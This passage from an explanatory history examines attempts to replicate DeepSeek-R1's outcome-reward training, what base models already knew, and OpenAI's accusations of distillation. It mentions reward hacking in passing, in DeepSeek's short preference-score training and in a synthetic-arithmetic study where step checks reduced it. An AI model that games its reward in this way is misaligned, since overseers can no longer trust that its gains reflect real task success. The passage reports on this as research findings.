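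Imitation was the better way to get a good small model. DeepSeek's engineers tried both approaches on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of training with outcome rewards, while the same base model scored 72.6 percent after imitating about 800,000 samples made with R1. A high score from a model trained on R1's outputs therefore mostly reflects how good R1 was.

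Open-R1, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face started in early 2025, covered both imitation and reinforcement learning. Volcengine's *动手复现 DeepSeek-R1-Zero 顿悟时刻*, a Chinese tutorial on reproducing R1-Zero, lists Open-R1's code for generating training data, imitating that data and running GRPO. The project also published OpenR1-Math-220k, a large collection of mathematics problems with solutions written by R1. Training a model to imitate those solutions doesn't test R1's method, but other teams could use the problems without the solutions. The same tutorial calls OpenThoughts the most mature replication of R1, even though that project used only supervised training.

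### Five projects with outcome rewards

*TinyZero*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), was online by January 24, four days after R1. On January 25, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) posted an account of SimpleRL, a project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In March, much of the same group extended the work to ten base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

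Two larger projects also published papers that month. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong. Both projects were only partly academic, since companies helped run them.

| Project | Start | Released | Base model | Training questions | Scale of training | Result |
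|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | As a reproduction of R1-Zero | By January 24 | Qwen2.5 | Countdown number puzzles | Two H200 chips | Reproduced the method on a simple game |
| SimpleRL | Partly before R1 | January 25 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 from MATH | 8 answers per question | AIME rose from 16.7% to 33.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | As a follow-up to R1 | March | Ten models, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | About 8,000 from GSM8K and MATH | 8 answers per question | Average score rose for all ten |
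| Open-Reasoner-Zero | As a follow-up to o1 and R1 | March | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | 129,000 | About 9.8 million answers for the largest model | 48.1% on AIME |
| DAPO | As a follow-up to R1 | March 17 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | Roughly 2.6 million answers, plus discarded ones | 50% on AIME |

In all five projects, the reward came from checking the final answer, and no person chose subquestions or judged the steps. Hu and colleagues used PPO with a value model, but the value model learned only from whether final answers were right, so it did not add step-by-step supervision.

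### What small models learned

TinyZero, the cheapest of these tests, trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 24, one solution is (6 ÷ 2) × (3 + 5). A program can check any attempt instantly. Volcengine's tutorial reports that the original developers used two H200 chips, whereas DeepSeek had used 512 H800s for R1-Zero. Because the puzzle is narrow, success at it shows that the training loop works at small scale but is little evidence of general mathematical ability.

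SimpleRL used real mathematics problems and compared outcome rewards with imitation. Zeng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate worked solutions to 8,000 MATH problems, and another on the same problems with outcome rewards. Across five mathematics tests, imitation lowered the average score from 30.2 to 26.5 percent, while outcome rewards raised it to 48.8 percent. On AIME, the base model solved 5 of 30 problems, the imitation-trained model solved 1, and the model trained with outcome rewards solved 10.

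At least for this model, then, training on human demonstrations worked less well than training with a simple answer check. The outcome-trained model also roughly matched Eurus-2-7B-PRIME and rStar-Math-7B, which were built on the same base model but used more complicated training methods and, by the group's count, at least 50 times as much data.

The individual AIME scores are noisy because they come from one attempt at each of 30 problems. When the group later trained the same base model for SimpleRL-Zoo, the trained model scored 40.0 percent with one attempt per problem but 24.0 percent averaged over 32 attempts.

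SimpleRL-Zoo also included models from outside the Qwen family, such as Meta's Llama and two from Mistral. The researchers used GRPO and the same training settings for all ten models. The table gives percentage scores before and after training for six of them. The AIME figures are averages over 32 attempts, and the last column is an average over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Six tests |
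|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 → 75.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 0.5 → 13.1 | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5 → 90.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 | 37.2 → 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9 → 95.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 | 45.9 → 61.9 |

The weaker models improved greatly on grade-school problems but hardly at all on AIME. Some of the grade-school improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer properly, since base models often keep writing past the end. Although its scores don't show it, many of Mistral-7B's answers hit the length limit, and the researchers found incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

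These results help explain an apparent conflict with DeepSeek's experience. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early runs on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters consistently failed, and recommends large models for this kind of research. DeepSeek's engineers judged those runs mainly by AIME. By that standard, DeepSeek-Math-7B's training in SimpleRL-Zoo would also have looked like a failure, even though the model's GSM8K score nearly tripled. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did well on AIME with the same number of parameters, so size isn't the whole explanation. A model seems to need enough mathematical knowledge to solve some of the problems before training can make it solve more.

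SimpleRL-Zoo also provides better evidence about decomposition than studies of the finished R1, which had learned from examples that people selected and rewrote. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for habits in the models' answers, including setting subgoals, checking results and backtracking to try something else. In the two smallest Qwen models, subgoals became four to five times as common during training. The larger models mostly set subgoals already, so this changed little. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking were nearly absent before training and appeared in about half of the answers afterward.

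The small models began dividing problems into parts more often because it helped them reach right answers. Nobody had told them to do this or rewarded them for it.

### One base model, several recipes

DeepSeek's 47.0 percent on Qwen2.5-32B gave other teams a target on a model they could download. Yu and colleagues first tried ordinary GRPO on it and got only 30 percent. They wrote that other groups had run into similar trouble, and they suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details.

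They eventually reached 50 percent by changing the training one piece at a time.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | Problem that the change addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% | |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36% | Sound reasoning lost points for being unfinished |
| Raise the upper clip | 38% | Answers became too alike |
| Penalize excess length gradually | 41% | A sudden penalty gave a confusing signal |
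| Weight every token equally | 42% | Tokens in long answers counted for too little |
| Replace questions with all right or all wrong answers | 50% | Such questions gave the model nothing to learn from |

Because the researchers added each change to the earlier ones, the table doesn't show how much any change would have helped by itself.

With the usual clip setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty. Unusual continuations therefore have little chance to become common, and the answers in a group become nearly identical, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2.

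Their gradual length penalty began at 16,384 tokens and reached a full point at 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between, lost half a point.

They also changed how GRPO averages over tokens. The original formula averages within each answer before averaging across answers, so each token in a 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. The model then learns little from good long reasoning, and training barely discourages long stretches of repetition or gibberish. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point, but the researchers found it made training more stable.

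Yu and colleagues got their largest gain by replacing questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. GRPO provides no training signal on these questions, and the always-right ones become more common as the model improves. They kept sampling until they had a full batch of questions with both right and wrong answers. This required more sampling, but the model reached the same performance in less time.

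The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* supports the suspicion that details were missing. It lists a clip setting of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, fifty times the usual value, and warns that a lower value can make the model worse. At that setting, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.11 before the clip had any effect. DeepSeek and the DAPO team had evidently met a similar problem and loosened the clip.

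Still, undisclosed settings may not explain the whole gap between 30 and 47 percent. DeepSeek trained its version on mathematics, programming and science questions and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Yu and colleagues trained only on mathematics and set a shorter limit. To make answers easy to check, they had a language model rewrite many questions to have whole-number answers. For example, a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 became one that asked for 11 + 2 + 6, or 19.

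### PPO works too

Hu and colleagues reached 48.1 percent with the same base model, using PPO instead of GRPO. They removed the penalty for moving away from a reference model and gave one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. They did not reward the correct format, because the model soon learned it anyway.

PPO worked only with the right value of a setting called λ. PPO calculates a token's advantage as

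Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ. Here rₜ is any reward received at token t, Vₜ is the value model's prediction at that point, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out and leave

Aₜ = R − Vₜ

where R is the reward for the final answer. This is close to what GRPO does, except that GRPO replaces the prediction Vₜ with the average reward of the group.

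A common default for λ is 0.95. At that setting, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. In an answer thousands of tokens long, the training signal for most tokens would come from the value model's estimates instead of from the result. Hu and colleagues found training slow and unstable at 0.95 and steady at 1, and DeepSeek later reported the same sensitivity. Someone who tried PPO with the default could easily have concluded that outcome rewards didn't work.

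Hu and colleagues also found that progress soon stalled when they trained only on MATH's 7,500 problems, but continued with larger and more varied sets. This probably explains much of why Qwen2.5-32B reached 48.1 percent in their project but only 27.2 percent in SimpleRL-Zoo, which used about 8,000 fairly easy questions.

Hu and colleagues reported needing only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each step used 8,192 answers, compared with DeepSeek's 512. Their largest model trained on about 9.8 million answers over 1,200 steps, while DeepSeek's run used a little over 5 million if it stopped soon after 10,000 steps. The new recipe was simpler, but by this measure it needed more answers. The DAPO team's claim to have halved the number of steps is a fairer comparison because its steps also used 512 answers, though the team also generated and discarded others.

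The three projects' AIME scores of 47.0, 48.1 and 50 percent are too close for their order to mean much. AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the scores are all within about one problem of each other. The important result is that two outside teams matched DeepSeek, one with a modified GRPO and the other with plain PPO.

Later work simplified training further. *JustRL* (2025) reported leading results for two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained in a single stage with fixed settings. This training used about half as much computation as more elaborate methods.

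The simplest recipe still needed some adjustment for weaker models. Zeng and colleagues found that a strict format reward, such as requiring the answer in a box, could limit a model's progress. A model that struggles with instructions may solve a problem but lose the reward over presentation, so it learns to avoid risk instead of exploring. Training failed when the questions were too hard. The researchers had to match the difficulty to each model, and gave some models simpler prompts. These were human choices about the questions and the scoring, but none involved showing a model how to break up a problem.

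The recipe worked for other teams, with different algorithms, and on as few as two chips. These replications are strong evidence that amplification's overseer and imposed subquestions are unnecessary for problems with checkable answers.

### Replication and independent discovery

The replications don't show that DeepSeek's method was independent of alignment research, or that others would have found it. Before the R1 paper came out on January 20, researchers trying to copy o1 had to decide whether to invest in tree search, process rewards, human demonstrations or something else. Anyone who had read the paper knew that a model could learn to reason without the first three.

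Four of the five projects were intended as follow-ups to R1, so they don't count as independent discoveries. Their successes also aren't entirely separate from one another, because most used Qwen models, which may have been unusually easy to train this way.

SimpleRL is the exception. Zeng and colleagues wrote that they had completed many of their experiments before R1 came out and had "independently converged" on a similar approach. This is plausible because their post appeared only five days after R1, with results on several tests and working code. They had also used PPO, whereas a team that began by copying R1 would more naturally have chosen GRPO.

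But this is the group's own account, and the post doesn't date the individual experiments. Some may have come after R1, since the group wrote only "many." The R1 paper could also have influenced which results the researchers emphasized, or prompted them to publish unfinished work. On a slide in an April 2025 lecture, project leader Junxian He (2025) described reinforcement learning as "not a new thing" but called the emergence of long chains of thought with self-reflection new. The group may have had the training method before January 20 without recognizing everything that R1 later made famous.

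Even if the post's account is entirely accurate, SimpleRL was independent of the R1 paper but not of all earlier work. The post places the work among many attempts to build models like o1, so the researchers already knew that some such method could succeed. They also used PPO, which language-model researchers had adopted for RLHF. The post contains no sign of amplification. SimpleRL therefore seems to have reached outcome rewards separately from R1, helped by OpenAI's example and perhaps by RLHF, but with no evident need for Christiano's proposal. Moonshot and Ai2 had also used outcome rewards before R1 appeared, and SimpleRL is a further case, from a university group working with a small model and little data.

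DeepSeek's own experiments on small models may be better evidence about independence than the replications. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME and 18.1 percent on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9 percent and 4.6 percent for Alibaba's instruction-following version.

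The paper is ambiguous about when these experiments took place. Taken literally, it dates them to before the launch of o1. That would mean DeepSeek had seen reinforcement learning produce a large gain in reasoning before OpenAI announced that it could, so the idea couldn't have come from the announcement. But the date may refer to when the base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, was trained. DeepSeek's stated reason for the timing was to make sure that the base model had never seen a reasoning model's output, which depends on when Alibaba trained it, not on when DeepSeek used it. The paper doesn't include a dated training log, which would settle the question.

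## 2025 and 2026: was the skill already in the base model, or copied from OpenAI?

R1-Zero and its replications all started from base models that had learned from a great deal of human writing, including worked solutions to mathematics problems. If a base model can already check its work and break a problem into parts, the reward may only make it do so more often. The people who wrote the training text, or the AI systems whose answers ended up in it, would then have provided some of what amplification's overseer was meant to provide. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, in which case R1's reasoning might have come from those models.

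### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

Two base models of about the same size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the number puzzle from TinyZero. Both models began with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO. At around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished with about 60 percent of the puzzles right, and Llama with about 30 percent.

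The researchers used another language model to look for four habits in the answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before any training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, even when compared with a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. An outcome reward can strengthen a habit only if the habit appears in some successful answers, so there was little for it to strengthen in Llama.

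To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and his coauthors briefly trained Llama to imitate examples before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, with instructions to display particular habits.

| What Llama imitated first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| An empty chain of thought, or meaningless filler of the same length as the real examples | About 30–35% |
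| Solutions with backtracking, alone or combined with other habits | Large improvement, with the best versions matching or passing Qwen |
| Solutions with all four habits but only wrong answers | The same as with correct solutions |

Llama evidently didn't need right answers to copy. It needed examples of how to go about the search, and the reward did the rest.

These examples all came from Countdown, so the researchers also tried training on more general mathematical text. They picked out mathematical web pages that contained the four habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, this Llama did about as well as Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of mathematics with few signs of the habits, improved little. Ordinary text can therefore supply the habits that reinforcement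 learning depends on, although the researchers found that checking and backtracking were uncommon in the 200,000 mathematical documents they sampled.

This is good causal evidence, since the researchers changed the habits and saw the outcome change, but it comes from small models and one narrow game. When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but, surprisingly, weakened subgoal setting, the habit closest to amplification. In SimpleRL-Zoo, small Qwen models set more subgoals as they trained on school mathematics, so whether splitting up a problem earns reward seems to depend on the problem.

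### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's "aha moment" as something that emerged during training. Less than three weeks after R1's release, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, questioned whether such a moment had emerged in the replications, because the base models used there already produced the language of self-reflection. But they hadn't yet tested R1-Zero's own base model.

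In March 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH problems, using R1-Zero's template. The base model sometimes wrote "Aha!" or proposed to verify the problem's conditions, and it once interrupted an answer with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

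DeepSeek counted uses of the word "wait" and found almost none early in R1-Zero's training. The two findings are compatible, because a behavior can be rare and still occur often enough for training to reinforce it. If it appears in 1 percent of answers, a batch of 512 will contain about five examples, and the reward can make it more common if those answers tend to be right. Training seems to have increased a behavior that the base model had already learned from its pretraining text.

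Liu and colleagues also tested the Qwen models that most replications used. Base models usually need a template to get them to answer a question, but Qwen2.5-Math did best without one. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests before any reinforcement learning.

| How the researchers presented the question | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| After four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
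| In R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| In Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| With no template | 33.1% | 38.2% |

They suspected that Alibaba's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers, which would mean these models were already partly trained as assistants.

The gains reported in the replications therefore depend partly on the starting prompt. With a suitable set of questions, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to roughly 40 percent accuracy whichever template it started with. That is a gain of about 32 points over its score with R1-Zero's template, but only about 7 over its score with the bare question, so much of the apparent learning was recovery from an unhelpful prompt. In another run, training on grade-school problems nearly doubled the model's accuracy on much harder tests, though such problems could hardly have taught it new mathematics.

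Llama-3.2-3B, which had no such head start, gained very little from reinforcement learning. It gained much more when the researchers first trained it on additional mathematical text.

Their third finding is that GRPO discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, because it averages over the tokens within each answer. The DAPO team also changed this averaging. When Liu and colleagues removed it, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stayed much shorter and accuracy did not fall. Some of the growth in answer length that people interpreted as deeper thinking may have been a side effect of GRPO's formula.

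### Does training add solutions or only make them likelier?

In 2024, DeepSeek's researchers noticed that reinforcement learning made right answers more frequent without raising the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this far more widely, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and with a large k it indicates which problems the model can solve at all.

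A made-up example shows how training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt but lower its pass@128, the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves the first on 80 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 2 to 40 percent, but its expected pass@128 falls from 92 to 50 percent because it can now solve only one of the two problems.

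Yue and colleagues found this pattern in almost all their tests. They compared base models with trained versions that other groups had released, including those from SimpleRL-Zoo and DAPO, on six mathematics tests and on programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In a training run of their own, single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

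A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. Of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5 percent of the time, 24 had at least one sound chain of thought. They also found sound reasoning for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Programming problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, showed the same pattern.

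By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate R1's outputs solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Imitating a stronger model can apparently teach a model solutions it would not have found on its own.

This suggests that the base model limits what outcome rewards can achieve, though the trained models came from fairly small runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually surpass the base model, and they didn't compare R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base. Also, a solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone without an answer key, who can't tell it from the 255 failures. Making such a solution the model's usual answer is a large practical gain, even if it adds nothing to what the model could in principle write.

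### Random rewards and leaked tests

In *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards thus produced nearly three-quarters of the gain, which raises the question of what the model learned from the correct rewards.

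In theory, random rewards should have no effect on average, because they push each token's probability up as often as down. One explanation for the gain is that GRPO's clipping affects the two directions differently. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.90 hits the lower limit at 0.72, but would hit the upper limit only at 1.08, which is impossible. For such a token, clipping can block downward pushes but not upward ones, so the model does more of what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well for it.

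Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6 percent of MATH problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead explains the effect by how training changes the spread of the model's choices. It argues that its training questions were not in Qwen's published sources, which is a reasonable check on those questions but doesn't rule out that the model had memorized the test.

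A third possibility is that strong models in general benefit from being nudged toward their usual behavior. *Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open, since the studies used different prompts, settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt matters too. It trained OLMo-2, an open model from Ai2, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether a line asking the model to solve a math problem preceded the tokens. The instruction alone seems to have brought out useful habits, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

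These findings mainly damage evidence based on Qwen2.5 models' higher scores on tests older than the models, including many of the headline results from the replications. The damage is limited, though. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo-2 improved little or got worse when trained with such rewards. On a new set of problems that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Memorization by Qwen also does not easily explain SimpleRL-Zoo's improvements in Mistral and Llama models.

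DeepSeek's models could have had a similar problem. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a filter that removed any text sharing ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or answer, but acknowledges that this would miss a paraphrase. R1's results on the 2025 AIME are therefore more reassuring than the filter.

### Experiments with known training data

Most of these arguments depend on what was in a base model's training data, which outsiders can't check for Qwen or DeepSeek-V3. Ai2 made this possible for its own model in November 2025, when it released OLMo 3 with its training data and with versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

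Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) went further in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the data themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic stories, which a program built from known chains of operations. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths and counted an answer as right only if both the steps and the result were correct.

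| Test problems | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | More reliable on one attempt, but no new problems solved |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | Solves more, if training used problems of this length |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Also solves more after training on 11–14 operations |

Pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percent. Training on problems that were too easy only sharpened existing skills, and problems that were too hard gave the model nothing to learn from. This explains why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues had tested mathematics and programming, which the pretraining text covers heavily, while studies that reported new abilities had used unfamiliar artificial tasks.

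A second experiment tested how much exposure to a new setting the base model needs before reinforcement learning can transfer a skill to it. The researchers took problems with the same underlying arithmetic but a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied the share of simple examples from the new setting in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill when that share was zero or 0.1 percent. At 1 percent it did, even on problems with 20 operations. The base model had to learn the basic steps in pretraining, but reinforcement learning could then train it to combine them into longer chains than any in the pretraining data.

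The models were thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base and were trained on only one kind of problem, so the exact thresholds won't apply to it. But the experiment refutes the claim that outcome rewards can never take a model beyond what its base model can do.

The study also offers some support for process rewards, because adding a check on the steps reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more accurate. The check was easy to add because a program had generated every problem and recorded every correct step. DeepSeek had no such record for real mathematics, which was one of its reasons for abandoning process rewards.

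### What the human text may have replaced

DeepSeek's researchers largely accept that the base model mattered. They write that DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" and could therefore produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. They argue that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring out this potential, rather than large amounts of human annotation.

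R1-Zero therefore avoided human demonstrations only in the reinforcement learning stage. Gandhi and colleagues had to train a weak base model, Llama-3.2-3B, on demonstrations before reinforcement learning improved it much.

The claim that amplification's ingredients are unnecessary is weakened less. In amplification, an overseer works on the particular question the model is about to learn from, whereas people who wrote web pages were not responding to the model's difficulties. If reading other people's worked solutions counted as amplification, learning from a textbook would too.

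The two approaches can also share pretraining. A lab that tried iterated amplification today would almost certainly start with a model trained on the same kind of text and add the overseer afterward. The methods should therefore be compared by what they add to the base model, and R1-Zero's engineers added questions, answers and a checker. The base-model studies do narrow the result, since they show that these additions are enough when the model can already solve some of the problems, but not that they would be enough for a model with no relevant habits.

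### What OpenAI alleged, and about which models

Copying would have been a shortcut for DeepSeek, because a model can learn solutions by imitation that it might not find through reinforcement learning. OpenAI has made two accusations of copying, about different models.

The first accusation followed R1's release. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes media reports from January 2025 that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, a Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorization. In the same period, Mark Chen of OpenAI publicly credited DeepSeek with finding some of o1's core ideas independently. Both positions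 can be true, because a company could develop a training method independently and still use a competitor's outputs as data.

OpenAI made its second accusation in a memo of February 12, 2026 to the US House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek was using distillation as part of "ongoing efforts to free ride" on American labs' work. According to the memo, accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The Straits Times describes the memo as being about the training of R1's successors, so it is weak evidence about how DeepSeek built R1 more than a year earlier. A report in The Indian Express that a DeepSeek model of October 2026 relied on outputs from GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence for the same reason.

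### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. According to the revised paper, the base model was pretrained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose, including during the last phase of pretraining (the "cooldown"). But DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

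The paper also gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. If that is right, the OpenAI answers in the data came from earlier models such as GPT-4. Those answers could have included useful step-by-step solutions, but not o1's long chains of thought. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, although the Shanghai group showed that careful prompting could elicit long solutions.

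Outsiders can't check the cutoff or the list of sources, because DeepSeek hasn't published the data. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher complains that the main text of the *Nature* article covers the training data in one sentence. The supplement gives the number of mathematics and programming questions, but not where they came from or how DeepSeek collected them.

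R1-Zero's early behavior gives some indirect evidence that its base model had not absorbed much of o1's reasoning. R1-Zero began training with short answers and a low AIME score, whereas imitating R1's outputs was enough to give a much smaller Qwen model a high score. If the base model had absorbed a lot of o1's reasoning, R1-Zero would probably have started with longer answers and a higher score, though a small amount might have had no visible effect.

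Copying from OpenAI is harder to rule out for R1 than for R1-Zero. R1's supervised stage reused part of the data from DeepSeek-V3 for tasks such as writing and answering factual questions, and the paper doesn't identify the source of all that data. This matters for the originality of R1 as a product, but not much for the training method, because R1-Zero learned to reason without any supervised stage.

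### A control that predates o1

DeepSeek's best answer to the copying question is its training run on Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model before o1 came out, so its training data can't have included anything written by o1. After DeepSeek's training, the model still scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, nearly three times the score of Alibaba's instruction-following version. It is unclear whether DeepSeek did this training before o1 came out, but only the age of the base model matters for the copying question.

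The trained version from the same run was also well ahead on the 2025 AIME. Leaked test answers can't explain that lead, because the exam did not exist when Alibaba built the model.

The control doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek compared the trained model with Alibaba's assistant rather than with the base model before training. Qwen2-Math-7B's training data may also have included answers from older OpenAI models. The trained model scored 22.3 percent, far below R1-Zero's 77.9. The experiment shows that the method can produce a substantial gain without help from o1, but not that all of R1-Zero's gain came without such help.

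Outside evidence points in the same direction. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which dates from February 2024, more than doubled its average score in SimpleRL-Zoo.

### The judgment of the referees

*Nature* published the paper on September 17, 2025, after what *Scientific American* describes as probably the first peer review of a major language model. In response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less humanlike terms and added details about the data and safety.

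Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, the company behind the Open-R1 project, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But other labs' replications suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough to work without them, and he considered it "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication."

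Sun's standard is modest, since publications rarely let readers inspect a company's training data. Tunstall's argument is stronger, but it supports a different conclusion from DeepSeek's denial, because replications can show that copying was unnecessary but can't rule out that it happened. The replications also vary in how well they show it was unnecessary. Most used Qwen2.5 models, whose gains are hard to interpret because of their unusual pretraining and exposure to test questions.

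The dispensability claim requires only that o1's outputs were unnecessary, not that DeepSeek never used them. Even if DeepSeek had secretly trained R1 on them, other teams could still start from a public base model, reward it for right answers and see it improve without an overseer.

The claim of independence is easier to challenge, but mainly because DeepSeek may have relied on OpenAI's work. The OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web data probably came mostly from models trained with RLHF, so alignment research may have faintly influenced R1 through its training data as well as its algorithm. The same is true of any model trained on the web after 2022. Deliberate copying would mean a much greater reliance on OpenAI, and would make DeepSeek's account of R1 false. It still wouldn't connect R1 to amplification unless OpenAI had used amplification to train the models that DeepSeek copied, and OpenAI's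 published descriptions of o1 give no sign of that. DeepSeek's engineers also couldn't have learned from a collection of o1's answers how OpenAI had rewarded them.

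## 2025 and 2026: overseers and task decomposition where answers cannot be checked

R1-Zero learned to reason without an overseer, but only on questions whose answers a program could check, which excluded proofs. DeepSeek kept R1's training on preference scores short because of reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* states that reinforcement learning could eventually solve any task a verifier can evaluate, however hard people find it. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotation to create training examples and called scaling up reinforcement learning an open challenge.

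Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification for tasks that are hard to score. If such tasks later required overseers or imposed task decomposition, then labs could do without them only where an answer key exists.

### A model that grades proofs

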